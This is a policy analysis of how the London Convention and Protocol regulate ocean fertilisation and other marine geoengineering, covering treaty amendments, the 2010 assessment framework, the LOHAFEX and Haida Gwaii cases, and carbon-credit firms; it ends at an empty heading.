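The parties have used both amendment procedures for carbon dioxide storage under the seabed. In November 2006 they added carbon dioxide to the reverse list in annex 1, and the change was in force by February 2007. Letting countries export carbon dioxide for storage required changing an article. The parties adopted that amendment in 2009, and it also needs 37 acceptances. In *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, Dixon (2025), who follows the talks for the carbon capture research programme IEAGHG, reports that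 15 governments had accepted it after sixteen years.

The parties had to create annex 4 by the slow procedure because article 22 requires new annexes to follow the procedure in article 21. Article 22 also prevents an annex connected with a change to the articles from taking effect before that change does. Once annex 4 is in force, adding a technique would amend an existing annex, so the fast procedure should apply.

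In paragraph 5 of the resolution, the parties decided to develop guidance for listing more activities, including "a multi-stakeholder approach consistent with article 21". This leaves some room for doubt, because a government that wanted to slow a new listing could cite the phrase as evidence that the parties meant each entry to go through article 21. That reading is weak because the amendment leaves unchanged article 22, which already covers amendments to every annex except annex 3, on arbitration. A decision to write guidance is a poor basis for adding another exception.

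An AI treaty would also need something like tacit acceptance, because its list would be useless within a few years if two-thirds of governments had to ratify the addition of every new training method.

### Four more techniques

Since 2022 the parties have been working on four other techniques:

- **Ocean alkalinity enhancement** adds alkaline material, or uses electricity, to make seawater absorb more carbon dioxide.
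- **Biomass sinking** sends seaweed or crop waste to the deep ocean, along with the carbon it contains.
- **Surface albedo enhancement** uses microbubbles, foam or reflective particles to make the sea surface reflect more sunlight.
- **Marine cloud brightening** sprays fine sea salt into low clouds so that they reflect more sunlight.

The parties had long had reasons to consider techniques other than iron fertilisation. A 2019 review by GESAMP, a group of scientists that advises the United Nations on marine pollution, covered 27 approaches. According to Redgwell, the group found too little information about any of them for a robust assessment. By 2022 companies were also interested, and Dixon writes that the parties and their scientific advisers issued statements in 2022 and 2023 stressing that the work was urgent.

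In 2022 the parties said only that marine geoengineering techniques needed careful evaluation. In 2023, according to IMO's *45th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention*, they went further and said that the techniques could have harmful effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", and that activities other than legitimate scientific research should be deferred. The quoted words come from the 2013 definition, so the parties were in effect saying that all four techniques could meet its test of potential harm, which is a step towards listing them.

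The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol softened their tone in 2024, when their *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* mentioned potential benefits for limiting climate change alongside the risks. The IMO reported that the parties also hoped to approve definitions of the four techniques at their next meeting and were considering whether to introduce new regulation or use existing rules.

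The definitions were still unfinished in 2025. IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, published that year, calls them "working definitions", and the parties sent them back for more work. The parties noted that private companies were among those carrying out marine geoengineering, and some worried about the effects on poor countries and small islands. They asked a correspondence group, which works by exchanging documents between meetings, to identify options for listing the new techniques under article 6bis, draft legal text where appropriate, and report in October 2026. The group is to consider each technique separately, so the parties need not use the fertilisation entry for all four.

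Cloud brightening is the least likely of the four to fit the amendment, because ships would spray droplets into the air and article 6bis covers only matter placed "into the sea". The scientific advisers were drafting assessment frameworks for the other three in 2025, but the statement mentions none for cloud brightening. Redgwell reports that the parties consider the other three to be within the definition of marine geoengineering but disagree about whether cloud brightening falls under the treaties at all. She also doubts that lawyers can treat the ocean and sky separately if the effects end up in the ocean. That argument would only help cloud brightening meet the definition. The parties would still need a broad reading of "placement of matter into the sea", or a change to article 6bis.

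### Amending an amendment

The parties also disagree about whether they can add anything to annex 4 yet. Dixon describes a continuing debate over whether they can amend the 2013 amendment before it enters into force.

The objection is that Article 22 provides for changes to the Protocol's annexes, and annex 4 is not yet one of them. The governments that accepted the 2013 amendment accepted an annex with one entry. If the parties now added alkalinity enhancement to that annex, it would be unclear whether the earlier acceptances still counted, and some governments might have to go back to their parliaments.

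Still, the states that make a treaty can generally change it by agreement. The parties could adopt a second amendment now that takes effect only if the 2013 amendment does. Existing acceptances would stand, but governments would have two texts to accept instead of one. Or the parties could replace the 2013 amendment with a fuller version and start collecting acceptances again from zero. Neither option is attractive when the 2013 text has been so slow to win support.

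The parties could instead adopt a non-binding resolution, an option Redgwell also discusses. They could do this at a single meeting, as they did for ocean fertilisation in 2008, and could also address the resolution to members of the older Convention. This has not been quick either. The Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering submitted a draft in August 2024, but the parties were still asking for a draft resolution at the end of their 2025 meeting.

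The parties were told in 2025 that the best way forward was for more of them to accept the 2013 amendment. This is probably right, because enough acceptances would end the dispute and make the fast procedure available. But a government may reasonably want to know what annex 4 will contain before it accepts the amendment, and the parties can't easily settle the annex's contents until enough governments have accepted.

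### Nine acceptances in twelve years

In 2016 the United Kingdom became the first state to accept the amendment, according to the IMO. The Netherlands passed its approval act in 2018, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*, which gives no date of entry into force. By the autumn 2025 meeting, nine states had accepted: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. All but Australia are European. Dixon counts three of the nine as new since the previous year's meeting.

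The number of acceptances needed has also risen. The Protocol had 43 parties when they adopted the amendment in October 2013 (PortNews, 2013), so the amendment needed 29 acceptances. By late 2025 there were 55 parties and it needed 37. Each new party that joins without accepting the amendment makes it harder to bring into force. The shortfall fell only from 29 to 28 in those twelve years.

If three parties accepted the amendment each year and no new parties joined the Protocol, it would enter into force in about 2035. At the average pace since 2013, it would take until the 2060s.

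Whether a state accepts the 2013 amendment seems to depend a good deal on whether its government has officials working on the Protocol and its parliament has time to spare. Comparison with the export amendment suggests that these constraints explain the delay better than opposition to the rule does. Several governments badly want to ship carbon dioxide abroad for storage, yet the export amendment had collected only 15 acceptances in sixteen years. Eight of the nine states that have accepted the 2013 amendment have also accepted the export amendment, and the ninth, Germany, was preparing to do so in 2025. Redgwell, who calls the uptake of the 2013 amendment "very sluggish", points out that states have been slow to join the Protocol itself.

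That can't be the whole explanation, because seven states, including France, South Korea and Sweden, have accepted the export amendment but not the geoengineering one. They were able to accept one Protocol amendment, so they presumably care less about the geoengineering one or have doubts about it.

Governments may have several reasons for not accepting the amendment. The 2008 and 2010 resolutions already tell them not to allow commercial fertilisation, so acceptance would change little that officials would notice. The amendment lists only ocean fertilisation, which few people were doing at sea, while much of the recent concern is about other techniques. The parties also haven't agreed what annex 5's restriction on economic gain means, and a government that hopes to have a carbon removal industry might not want to bind itself until they do. It is hard to judge from a list of acceptances how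 much each of these reasons matters.

Governments have found a way round the same delay for the export amendment. In 2019 the parties agreed that states could apply it provisionally, before its entry into force, and by autumn 2025 twelve had declared that they would. They have made no similar arrangement for the geoengineering amendment. The incentives differ, since applying the export amendment provisionally lets a country do something the Protocol forbids, whereas applying the geoengineering amendment early would only add to its duties. A treaty restricting AI training would also require governments to give something up, so the geoengineering amendment is the better guide to how quickly they might accept it.

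In 2025 the parties drew up a work plan to increase acceptances of both the Protocol and the amendment.

### What binds states in the meantime

The Protocol's ban on dumping still binds its parties, and the 2008 and 2010 resolutions still guide how they apply it to ocean fertilisation. When the amendment enters into force, the resolutions will remain the relevant texts for any party that hasn't accepted it. If exactly 37 of the 55 parties have accepted it by then, the resolutions will remain the relevant texts for the other 18.

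Parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the general treaty on rights and duties at sea, must also prevent and control marine pollution, assess activities that may cause serious harm, and pay due regard to other states' interests. These duties are binding but very general. Redgwell argues that the 2010 framework, though not itself binding, helps to specify what they require. A government that let a fertilisation project go ahead without assessing it would find it harder to show that it had met these duties.

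States that have accepted the amendment may have a small additional duty. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has consented to a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect. Germany, for example, could hardly license a company to fertilise the sea for profit. But the duty ends if entry into force is "unduly delayed", and a government could argue that more than twelve years is an undue delay.

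Less law covers the four newer techniques. In 2008 the parties agreed that ocean fertilisation is contrary to the treaties' aims unless it is research, but they have not agreed the same for alkalinity enhancement or biomass sinking. A government that receives a commercial proposal can refer to the parties' 2023 statement that such work should be deferred. Otherwise, it has to decide for itself whether the placement is contrary to the treaty's aims.

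## How does the assessment decide what is legitimate research?

The parties to the two dumping treaties adopted the assessment framework on 14 October 2010, in resolution LC-LP.2. In 2008 they had defined legitimate research as whatever a government has assessed and accepted, so what qualifies for the research exemption depends almost entirely on the framework. A government first checks whether a proposal is properly scientific and then assesses how it could affect the sea.

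The early version of the assessment in IMO's *Draft report of the 1st Meeting of the Intersessional Technical Working Group* (2009) left some points open. In place of a rule about money, it had only a note that the legal experts might want to mention commercial activities. Greenpeace had just proposed "non-commerciality" as one of seven conditions for research. The draft also had a bracketed exemption for very small activities with an educational purpose.

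The parties dropped the exemption for small experiments. IMO's *Assessment Framework*, a page of guidance, explains that every experiment must go through the whole procedure, and that countries may not set their own thresholds for exempting small ones. In principle, a student who spreads a kilogram of iron sulphate at sea to grow plankton needs the same assessment as a team fertilising 1,000 square kilometres, though the student would have to supply much less information.

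### The four criteria

In the initial assessment, the government confirms that the proposal is for ocean fertilisation and then applies four criteria, set out in the resolution published by the IMO:

1. **Knowledge.** The activity must be designed to answer questions that will add to scientific knowledge. The team has to state its hypotheses and methods and justify why it could not reasonably get the answers in another way.
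2. **Money.** Economic interests should not influence the design, conduct or outcomes. Nobody should make a financial or economic gain "arising directly from the experiment or its outcomes". Payment for services is allowed, and so are "future financial impacts of patented technology".
3. **Peer review.** Other scientists must review the proposal at appropriate stages, and the government should take their findings into account.
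4. **Publication.** The team must commit itself to publishing in peer-reviewed journals and to releasing its data by a stated time.

A proposal that fails any of these criteria goes no further unless the team revises it. The knowledge criterion is probably the most useful scientifically, because a team has to explain why a computer model or a tank of seawater would not do. The publication criterion is easier to get round because it requires only a promise. The framework has no penalty for a team that collects its data and never publishes, although a government could make publication a condition of its approval.

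Annex 5 in IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8) on the Amendment to the London Protocol* (2013) repeats the four criteria and adds two. The methods must reflect the best available science, and the team must have the money for the whole programme before it starts.

### An invented experiment

Suppose a South African university wants to know how much of the carbon in an iron-fed bloom sinks below 1,000 metres. Its ship would load about 50 tonnes of iron sulphate, containing 10 tonnes of iron, in Cape Town and spread it over 1,000 square kilometres of the high seas, at 50 degrees south and 20 degrees east. The crew would add it in four doses, ten days apart, each raising the iron concentration in the top 50 metres by about 0.9 nanomoles per litre. A public research council would pay for everything, including six months of measurements, and neither the council nor the university would sell anything.

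This proposal should pass the initial assessment, because no tank can reproduce a kilometre of moving water and currents diluted the smaller patches in earlier experiments. The government then informs the treaties' secretariat that the initial assessment is complete, and the environmental assessment begins.

The assessment starts with problem formulation, in which the team describes the experiment in full, including who is taking part, who is paying, what will go into the water and how, and where it should end up. The team also chooses "assessment endpoints", the features of the ecosystem that need protection. These might be oxygen in deeper water, toxins in the plankton, and the nutrients that reach islands to the east.

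It then writes the impact hypothesis, the same kind of statement that the Protocol requires for ordinary waste. The team might predict that:

- the bloom will cover no more than 3,000 square kilometres and fade within three months
- it will use up about a fifth of the nitrate in the top 50 metres
- oxygen in the 400 metres below that will fall by no more than 5 per cent
- toxins will stay within the range of natural blooms in the region
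- nobody will be able to detect a change at South Africa's Prince Edward Islands, some 1,300 kilometres to the east

Measurements could prove any of these predictions wrong, whereas nobody could have tested a prediction that the effects would be "minor". The impact hypothesis is also separate from the scientific hypothesis about carbon, so all of its predictions could hold even if the experiment showed that hardly any carbon sinks.

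The team has to rank possible sites by how well they suit the test and limit unwanted effects, and by how far they are from places of special concern. It also needs two baselines, or descriptions of the sea without the added iron. A baseline for the short period just before the experiment lets the scientists see what the iron changed, and one for a longer period lets them tell an unusual change from normal variation between years. Long records are scarce in the Southern Ocean, and the team has to discuss how this gap affects its predictions.

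The exposure assessment describes where the iron will go, along with anything else the team adds, such as chemical tracers for following the patch. The effects assessment then describes how the sea will respond. The framework lists ten kinds of possible harm, including low oxygen, harmful algal blooms, the release of other climate-active gases, nutrient robbing, and the combined effect of several experiments close together.

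The oxygen prediction shows how a team can put an upper limit on a harm before the ship sails. Suppose the surface water contains 25 millimoles of nitrate per cubic metre and the bloom takes up a fifth of it. In a layer 50 metres deep, the plankton would then hold 250 millimoles of nitrogen under each square metre. Bacteria use roughly nine molecules of oxygen for each atom of nitrogen in the plankton they break down, so they would use about 2,250 millimoles of oxygen. Even if the whole bloom sank and rotted in the next 400 metres of water, oxygen there would fall by less than 6 millimoles per cubic metre, or 2 to 3 per cent. The 5 per cent in the impact hypothesis leaves some room for error.

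Risk characterisation combines the size of each harm with its probability. The framework offers this matrix as one way to do it:

| Probability | Severe harm | Moderate harm | Mild harm | Negligible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Medium or low | Very low |
| Medium | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
| Low | High or medium | Medium or low | Low | Very low |
| Negligible | High, medium or low | Medium or low | Low | Very low |

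The small loss of oxygen is probable but negligible, so the risk is very low. A toxic bloom might be a moderate harm with a low probability, which makes the risk medium or low. For a severe harm with a negligible probability, the matrix allows any rating from low to high, so it is least useful for the hardest decisions. According to the framework, both ratings will be "at best, semi-quantitative". Each government also chooses how to combine the separate risks into an overall conclusion.

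The last part of the environmental assessment is risk management. The team could avoid the season when seabirds are feeding their young, and agree to cancel the remaining doses if toxin or oxygen levels went outside the predicted range. The team could not remove iron already in the water, which is a good reason to add it in four doses.

### Who decides, and what a permit contains

South Africa would decide, and no international body would have to approve its decision. Other cases can involve several governments, because the ship's flag, port, funding and scientists may belong to different countries. The framework leaves those governments to agree on which should lead the assessment, but if the experiment is in one party's waters, that party should lead.

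The deciding government must consult "all stakeholders" before making a final decision, and must identify and notify the countries that the experiment might affect. Suppose a reviewer's model shows nutrient-poor water drifting past the Prince Edward Islands as far as France's Crozet Islands. South Africa should then notify France. The framework says consent should also be "sought", but it does not give France a veto.

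Under annex 5, governments should consider advice from independent international experts, especially when an experiment may affect the high seas or another country's waters, but these experts have no veto either. The parties agreed on arrangements for a roster of such experts in 2014, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering guidance agreed*. Ten years later they approved the forms for nominating people to it, according to the London Convention and London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting* (2024).

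In the invented case, one state would both pay for the experiment and judge it. This is a weakness because a government that has already funded a voyage has a reason to approve it. As the main safeguard, the government should publish the assessment and the authorisation when it makes its decision, so that scientists elsewhere can check them for mistakes.

The government should accept the proposal only if the team has completed every step satisfactorily and the conditions minimise environmental damage as far as practicable and maximise the scientific benefit. Under the 2010 framework, the authorisation must state where and for how long the activity may take place, and what monitoring and reporting are required. Under annex 5, permits issued under the amendment must also cover the type and source of the material, the method of placing it, measures to manage risk, and the removal of any equipment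 at the end.

As with ordinary waste, monitoring checks whether the permit's conditions are being met and whether the impact hypothesis is correct. If a prediction proves wrong, the government can change the conditions, close the site or revoke the authorisation. The team reports any impacts through the secretariat, so that the next government to assess such an experiment has better evidence.

### When the funder wants to sell carbon credits

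If a company paid for the voyage instead of the research council, and planned to sell credits for each tonne of carbon that sank below 1,000 metres, the ship, the iron, the scientists and the risk to the sea would all be the same.

The proposal fails the initial assessment because the sales would be a financial gain arising directly from the experiment. It never reaches the environmental assessment, so showing that the experiment is harmless would not help. The company also has a reason to distort the results. It earns more if the measured amount of carbon is larger, so it would benefit from stopping the measurements before any of the carbon came back up. The company could revise the proposal by donating the money, leaving the design to the university and giving up the credits.

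Many real projects would fall between a donation and a sale. A company might sell no credits from an experimental voyage but hope to sell them from later ones if the results are good, and the text is unclear on this case. On a strict reading, proof that the method works is an "outcome" of the experiment, and the company's future income depends on it. On a looser reading, income from a later voyage does not arise "directly" from the experiment. The exception for patents favours the looser reading, since it would be odd to let a company profit from a patented iron-spreading device but not from knowing where to spread the iron. Even so, the company would have to meet a separate and difficult condition by showing that its interests had not influenced the experiment's design.

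The word "gain" is also unclear. A university that sold credits only to cover the cost of its ship would make no profit, but the money it received would depend on how much carbon it reported. Annex 5 also requires the money to be available before work begins. A team relying on credits could meet that condition only by selling them in advance, and it would then owe its buyers a result.

These questions matter more now that businesses work on marine carbon dioxide removal, or mCDR. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) reports that some firms working on newer techniques fund themselves by selling carbon credits or through similar arrangements. At the parties' 2025 meeting, according to Dixon, many countries and campaign groups were concerned about private projects that seek income from credits and do not necessarily have permits or share their science. The parties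 did not settle what the bar on economic gain, in paragraph 8.4 of annex 5, means. In a statement published by the IMO, they gave a correspondence group the task of "coming to a common interpretation" of that paragraph.

At the 2024 meeting, Germany wanted only high-quality research "that would not be compromised by any interests". The *eNGO mCDR consensus statement* (2026), from environmental groups, would instead let a for-profit company run a field trial if the results are verified by independent firms whose pay does not depend on the trial's success. This would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, the temptation to overstate how much carbon was removed. It would do less to prevent bias in earlier choices, such as testing the method only where it is likely to look good. But large trials are expensive, and if governments exclude companies without funding the work themselves,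 some useful experiments will not take place.

### How much must a government know before it says yes?

Under paragraph 18 of Annex 5, an activity "shall not be considered further" if there is not enough information to determine its likely effects. Under paragraph 27, if an authority lacks the information to make the required findings at the permit stage, it must ask for more before it decides, or refuse the permit.

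The 2010 framework is more flexible. It says a government should reject a proposal or ask for changes if the risks or uncertainties are "so high as to be deemed unacceptable", which lets the government decide how much uncertainty is too much. A government could perhaps keep using this wording for iron even after the amendment takes effect, because a party that follows an adopted framework for a specific activity counts as complying with annex 5. One argument against this reading is that annex 5 also requires those specific frameworks to meet annex 5's own requirements. Paragraph 18 would apply directly to a technique without its own framework.

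Read literally, paragraph 18 could block the research that would supply the missing information. But according to paragraph 7, specific research may be necessary before governments can "effectively apply the assessment framework(s)".

The rule is workable if "likely effects" means the effects of the proposed experiment, not those of fertilising the ocean on a scale that would affect the climate. Paragraph 18 supports this reading because it refers to "the proposed placement activity". The South African team does not know how much carbon will sink, which is why it proposed the experiment, but it can calculate an upper limit on oxygen loss from the amount of nitrate in the water. It can also draw on earlier experiments, models and laboratory work, and the framework gives more weight to conclusions supported by several independent kinds of evidence.

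Ruling out harm beforehand becomes harder as experiments get bigger. Suppose a team wants to fertilise 100,000 square kilometres for three years to find out whether this starves fisheries thousands of kilometres away. The team can't rule out that harm beforehand, because the experiment is meant to test for it. Starting with smaller trials would help, but some effects may appear only at a large scale. A government would eventually have to accept a poorly understood risk or leave the question unanswered, and the precautionary approach favours leaving it unanswered.

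Some supporters of marine carbon removal believe the rules already hold research back. In August 2024 the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering submitted a draft resolution that would use annex 5 to define legitimate research for three newer techniques. In its *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024), Ocean Visions urged the parties not to act on the draft, arguing that it would have "a direct negative impact" on research. Ocean Visions also wrongly described the draft as adding techniques to annex 4, when it would have served as an interpretation of the existing treaties until the amendment took effect.

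Some delegations replied that the claim about research was wrong and that they were trying to build a system that protected the sea while allowing good science. They also complained that the first version of the statement seemed to be backed by more than 400 scientists, several of whom said they had not signed it. Ocean Visions revised the statement. The delegations had a fair point about the purpose of the rules, but a full assessment takes time and money, and the rule against exempting even tiny experiments makes the burden heavier than necessary.

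A revision of the framework could reduce that burden. In 2024 the scientific correspondence group on marine geoengineering suggested exploring how the effort of an assessment should depend on the experiment's size, and whether teams should start small and scale up in phases. It also suggested separating what is necessary from what is recommended, adding detail about monitoring and permit conditions, and possibly simplifying the risk assessment. By the 2025 meeting there was a draft revised framework, but the parties still wanted advice on how governments should apply it, with a way forward due in 2026.

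## What happened when ocean experiments tested the rules?

Two projects have tested the 2008 agreement at sea. The German government suspended the first, an Indo-German experiment called LOHAFEX, and then allowed it in January 2009. In the second, a company spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off western Canada in July 2012, and most of the world learned of it three months later. No research team seems to have carried out an iron experiment in the open ocean since LOHAFEX.

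### LOHAFEX, 2009

The Alfred Wegener Institute, which coordinates German polar research, planned the experiment with India's National Institute of Oceanography and shared the cost. Their team of 48 sailed on the icebreaker *Polarstern* with 20 tonnes of iron sulphate to spread over 300 square kilometres, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended* (2009). The ship was already on its way when Germany's environment ministry asked the research ministry to halt the work immediately. Sigmar Gabriel, the environment minister, reportedly wrote to the research minister that the experiment "destroys Germany's credibility" on biodiversity. According to TerraDaily, the research ministry told reporters it had believed that the institute had the environment ministry's agreement. By 14 January the research ministry had suspended the experiment and told the institute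 to commission an independent assessment.

The environment ministry relied on the biodiversity decision of May 2008, which exempted only small studies in coastal waters. It objected that LOHAFEX was not in coastal waters and that nobody had guaranteed independent monitoring (Federal Environment Ministry, 2009). Germany's nature conservation agency also found gaps in the risk assessment. The ministry was right that the site was not coastal, since it was in the middle of the South Atlantic, at 48 degrees south.

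The research ministry relied on outside reviewers, who found that the experiment broke neither environmental standards nor the international law in force, according to the Alfred Wegener Institute's *Polarstern expedition “LOHAFEX” can be conducted*. Their finding is compatible with the environment ministry's reading, because the biodiversity decision is a request rather than a binding rule, and the London resolution has no coastal limit. The same voyage could therefore qualify for the London resolution's research exemption but not the biodiversity decision's. On 26 January the research ministry let the voyage proceed, and the environment ministry published a statement of regret the same day.

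The London treaties gave the reviewers little guidance, because the assessment framework did not yet exist. *Rechtliche Steuerungsmöglichkeiten für experimentelle Erforschung der Meeresdüngung* (Schlacke, Markus and Much, 2012), a legal opinion for the German Environment Agency, points out that the treaties themselves did not require a permit for legitimate research, because the parties had classed it as placement rather than dumping. Germany therefore improvised a review in about two weeks while a ship waited at sea, and the ministry that funds the institute made the final decision.

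The two sides also argued about what the experiment was for. The environment ministry pointed to a magazine interview in which the project's head had predicted that objections to iron fertilisation would be "swept aside" once people felt helpless about climate change. Karin Lochte, the institute's director, denied that her staff were testing a way to store carbon. But whatever the scientists intend, an experiment that tracks where the carbon goes is useful both to oceanographers and to people hoping to sell carbon credits. A rule that depended on motive would therefore have been hard to apply.

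The crew started spreading iron on 27 January, inside an eddy, a rotating body of water that would hold the patch together. They dissolved 10 tonnes of iron sulphate, containing 2 tonnes of iron, in acidified seawater and released it in a spiral around two drifting buoys. They added another 2 tonnes of iron after 18 days and studied the patch for 39 days in all. (The team's first press release gave a total of six tonnes of iron, but the later scientific paper gives four.)

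In one experiment, adding iron to a patch of ocean made plankton grow but did not increase the amount of carbon that sank. *Iron fertilization enhanced net community production but not downward particle flux* (Martin, Rutgers van der Loeff and colleagues, 2013) reports that chlorophyll, a green pigment that indicates how much phytoplankton is present, roughly doubled. Living things in the patch gained about 21 millimoles of carbon per square metre per day, after subtracting what they breathed out. About 6 millimoles a day sank out of the surface water, much the same as outside the patch. Traps at 200 and 450 metres mostly caught about 1 millimole or less, and the catch did not rise after fertilisation. The traps drifted, so the scientists could not be certain each stayed under the patch, but measurements of a natural radioactive tracer also showed no increase in sinking carbon.

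The reason was a shortage of silicon. Diatoms need it for their glassy shells, which protect them from grazers, and earlier natural blooms had used it up. Other phytoplankton responded to the iron instead, and small crustaceans called copepods ate them. The second dose had no further effect. *Lohafex provides new insights on plankton ecology* (2009), a release carried by the International Polar Year, reports the team's conclusion that adding iron would not remove significant amounts of carbon dioxide across the northern half of the Southern Ocean, where silicon is generally scarce.

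LOHAFEX would probably have passed the framework the parties adopted in 2010. Public institutes paid for it, nobody sold credits, and the scientists announced their disappointing result within a week of reaching port.

### The Haida Gwaii release, 2012

Russ George, the founder of Planktos, returned to iron fertilisation by setting up the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation with Old Massett, a Haida village on the islands of Haida Gwaii in British Columbia. In July 2012 the corporation's chartered fishing boat spread 100 tonnes of iron sulphate and 20 tonnes of iron oxide about 370 kilometres west of the islands, near the edge of Canada's 200-nautical-mile zone. The project cost $2.5 million, according to *Iron-fertilizing experiment took place in worst possible spot, say scientists* (McKnight, 2012).

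If the company used the same form of iron sulphate as LOHAFEX, its 100 tonnes contained about 20 tonnes of iron. The largest earlier experiment had used 4 tonnes. Lukacs (2012), in *World's Biggest Geoengineering Test 'Violates' UN Rules*, reported that satellite images appeared to confirm George's claim of a bloom covering up to 10,000 square kilometres. However, a bloom where the iron was added doesn't prove that the iron caused all of it.

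The company hoped that more plankton would feed more salmon, and it planned to sell carbon credits. The salmon idea had a natural precedent. In 2008 ash from the Kasatochi volcano in Alaska fertilised the same part of the Pacific, and satellites recorded a doubling of chlorophyll over at least 1.5 million square kilometres. Some scientists linked the bloom to a later increase in salmon, but Buesseler and colleagues note that another researcher disputed the link because so many other things affect salmon numbers.

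The village seems to have heard more about the benefits than the risks. Guujaaw, then president of the Haida Nation, told campaigners that people in Old Massett were promised a salmon scheme and would not have supported it if they had known it might cause harm. According to the ETC Group (2013), the communities had also heard that they would earn carbon credits, but a newspaper investigation later found that there were none.

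The ETC Group tipped off the international press, and *The Guardian* published Lukacs's investigation in mid-October, while the parties to the biodiversity convention were meeting in Hyderabad, where delegates raised the case. The parties to the London treaties met about two weeks later, expressed grave concern, and repeated that governments should not allow ocean fertilisation except for legitimate research.

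Early reports called the release a "blatant violation" of two international moratoria. The 2008 texts are not binding in themselves, so the stronger legal objection was under Canadian law. Canada, a party to the Protocol, is responsible for what ships load in its ports. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that if the release had happened, it broke Canada's environmental protection act.

A government spokesman said Canadian officials had met the organisers in May, two months before the release, and talked to them about putting iron into the sea inside or outside Canadian waters. The environment department opened an investigation on 30 August, well before the press found out, and Global News reported in October that its enforcement branch was still investigating. In March 2013 officers with search warrants took paper and digital records, as Geoengineering Monitor's *B.C. village’s ocean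 fertilization experiment probed* (2013) describes. The company went to court to have a warrant quashed. It also dismissed George and recruited some respected scientists. No conviction seems to have followed.

The release would have failed the 2010 framework at the first stage because of the planned credits, and probably on its science as well. Oceanographers told McKnight that the site was one of the worst available, because large eddies pass through it and made it impossible to isolate the effect of the iron. Nobody could use the result to show that the iron had helped the salmon or harmed the sea. But the company went ahead without an assessment, so it made no difference how strict the assessment was. Canada might have stopped the voyage by acting on what its officials heard in May, but afterwards it could only investigate.

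### Seventeen years without a research trial

Scientists carried out thirteen major iron experiments between 1993 and 2009, by Buesseler and colleagues' count, of which LOHAFEX was the last. In the seventeen years since, the count has stayed at thirteen. (Their list leaves out the Haida Gwaii release.)

No proposal for an open-ocean iron experiment seems to have completed the 2010 framework either. In February 2026, Buesseler and colleagues still hoped their project would set a precedent by obtaining "the first high seas permits" under the London treaties. They belong to, or work with, Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions (ExOIS), a non-commercial research consortium led from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts.

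ExOIS wants to fertilise a patch 30 to 50 kilometres across in the northeast Pacific, about 260 kilometres from Ocean Station Papa, where scientists have measured the sea for decades. A ship would release a total of 10 to 50 tonnes of iron. Drifting buoys, underwater vehicles and satellites would then follow the bloom as it grew and decayed. Instruments would measure how much carbon reached 500 metres, because carbon that sinks that far at this site should stay out of the atmosphere for a century. The team would compare the patch with unfertilised water around it.

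The scientists would stop if they could not track the patch or measure the sinking carbon with confidence. They would also stop if oxygen fell too far, if the water produced enough nitrous oxide to begin cancelling the climate benefit, or if the plankton toxin domoic acid built up. They plan to set these limits in advance with coastal communities. The University of Hawai‘i at Mānoa release *Scientists outline case for next-generation ocean iron fertilization field trials* calls the limits "off-ramps".

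| | LOHAFEX | Haida Gwaii | ExOIS plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 4 tonnes | About 20 tonnes in the sulphate, plus the oxide | 10–50 tonnes |
| Area | 300 km² patch | Bloom of up to 10,000 km² | 900–2,500 km² patch |
| Observation | 39 days | Too poorly isolated to show an effect | More than 3–6 months |
| Money | Public institutes | A company hoping to sell credits | Public grants and donations |
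| Prior review | Two weeks, after the ship had sailed | None known | US permit and the London criteria |

ExOIS may use at least as much iron as the Haida Gwaii company did, so a limit on the amount could not distinguish the two projects. They differ in their design, their funding and whether anyone assesses them beforehand.

The consortium would apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which issues permits under the American law on dumping at sea. The agency has never issued such a permit for placing material on the high seas. Although the United States is not a party to the Protocol, ExOIS says it will meet the parties' research criteria and will take no money from groups seeking to sell credits from the trial.

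Progress has been slow. Scientific American's *Scientists Will Engineer the Ocean to Absorb More Carbon Dioxide* reported in 2024 that the group hoped to start trials as soon as 2026 and wanted $160 million for the whole programme. At the time, it had a $2 million federal grant for computer modelling, and several foundations have since contributed. In late September 2026, *New International Coalition Sets Principles For Responsible Iron-Based mCDR Research* (Ranevska, 2026) covered the launch of a wider research coalition, and the news was still about principles for such trials.

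### Companies that sell credits from other methods

Private firms have moved faster with techniques other than iron fertilisation. In October 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy up to 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide removal from Ebb Carbon over ten years. Ebb Carbon uses electricity to make seawater more alkaline. Planetary Technologies adds an alkaline mineral to the cooling water of a power station in Nova Scotia, and in 2025 it received credits for removing about 626 tonnes. Both companies work from the shore, where the London treaties largely do not apply.

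Running Tide, a company from Maine, used ships to sink thousands of tonnes of wood chips off Iceland in 2023. It had an Icelandic research permit but was also selling carbon credits. It closed in June 2024, blaming weak demand. The 2010 framework's bar on economic gain did not apply to Running Tide, because the framework covers only ocean fertilisation. If it had covered the company's method, the sales would have been hard to reconcile with that bar. In 2023 the parties also called for commercial use of newer techniques to be deferred, but the call was not binding.

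Gigablue's work comes closer to what the fertilisation rule covers. The company releases particles carrying nutrients, on which algae grow before sinking, and it announced in January 2025 that it had sold 200,000 tonnes' worth of carbon credits. Gigablue presents this as a distinct method, but a regulator would have to decide whether its principal intention is to stimulate plankton growth. If it is, the 2008 agreement allows assessed research but not a business selling carbon credits.

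The HOME Alliance (2026), an international coalition against geoengineering, sees a gap in these rules. In November it asked governments to uphold the biodiversity convention's "de facto moratorium" and to avoid vague phrases such as "ocean climate solutions" that companies might exploit. It also wants to keep marine carbon removal credits out of the Paris Agreement's carbon markets and national climate targets. Excluding the credits would affect shore-based companies that a dumping treaty can't reach, because it would limit their income.

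The campaigners are right that companies sell credits from poorly understood interventions in the sea. But most of these companies use methods that the parties never brought under the fertilisation rule, so they have not evaded it. Haida Gwaii is a clearer case of evasion, and nobody is known to have fertilised the sea with iron on that scale since.

### Did the rules stop the research?

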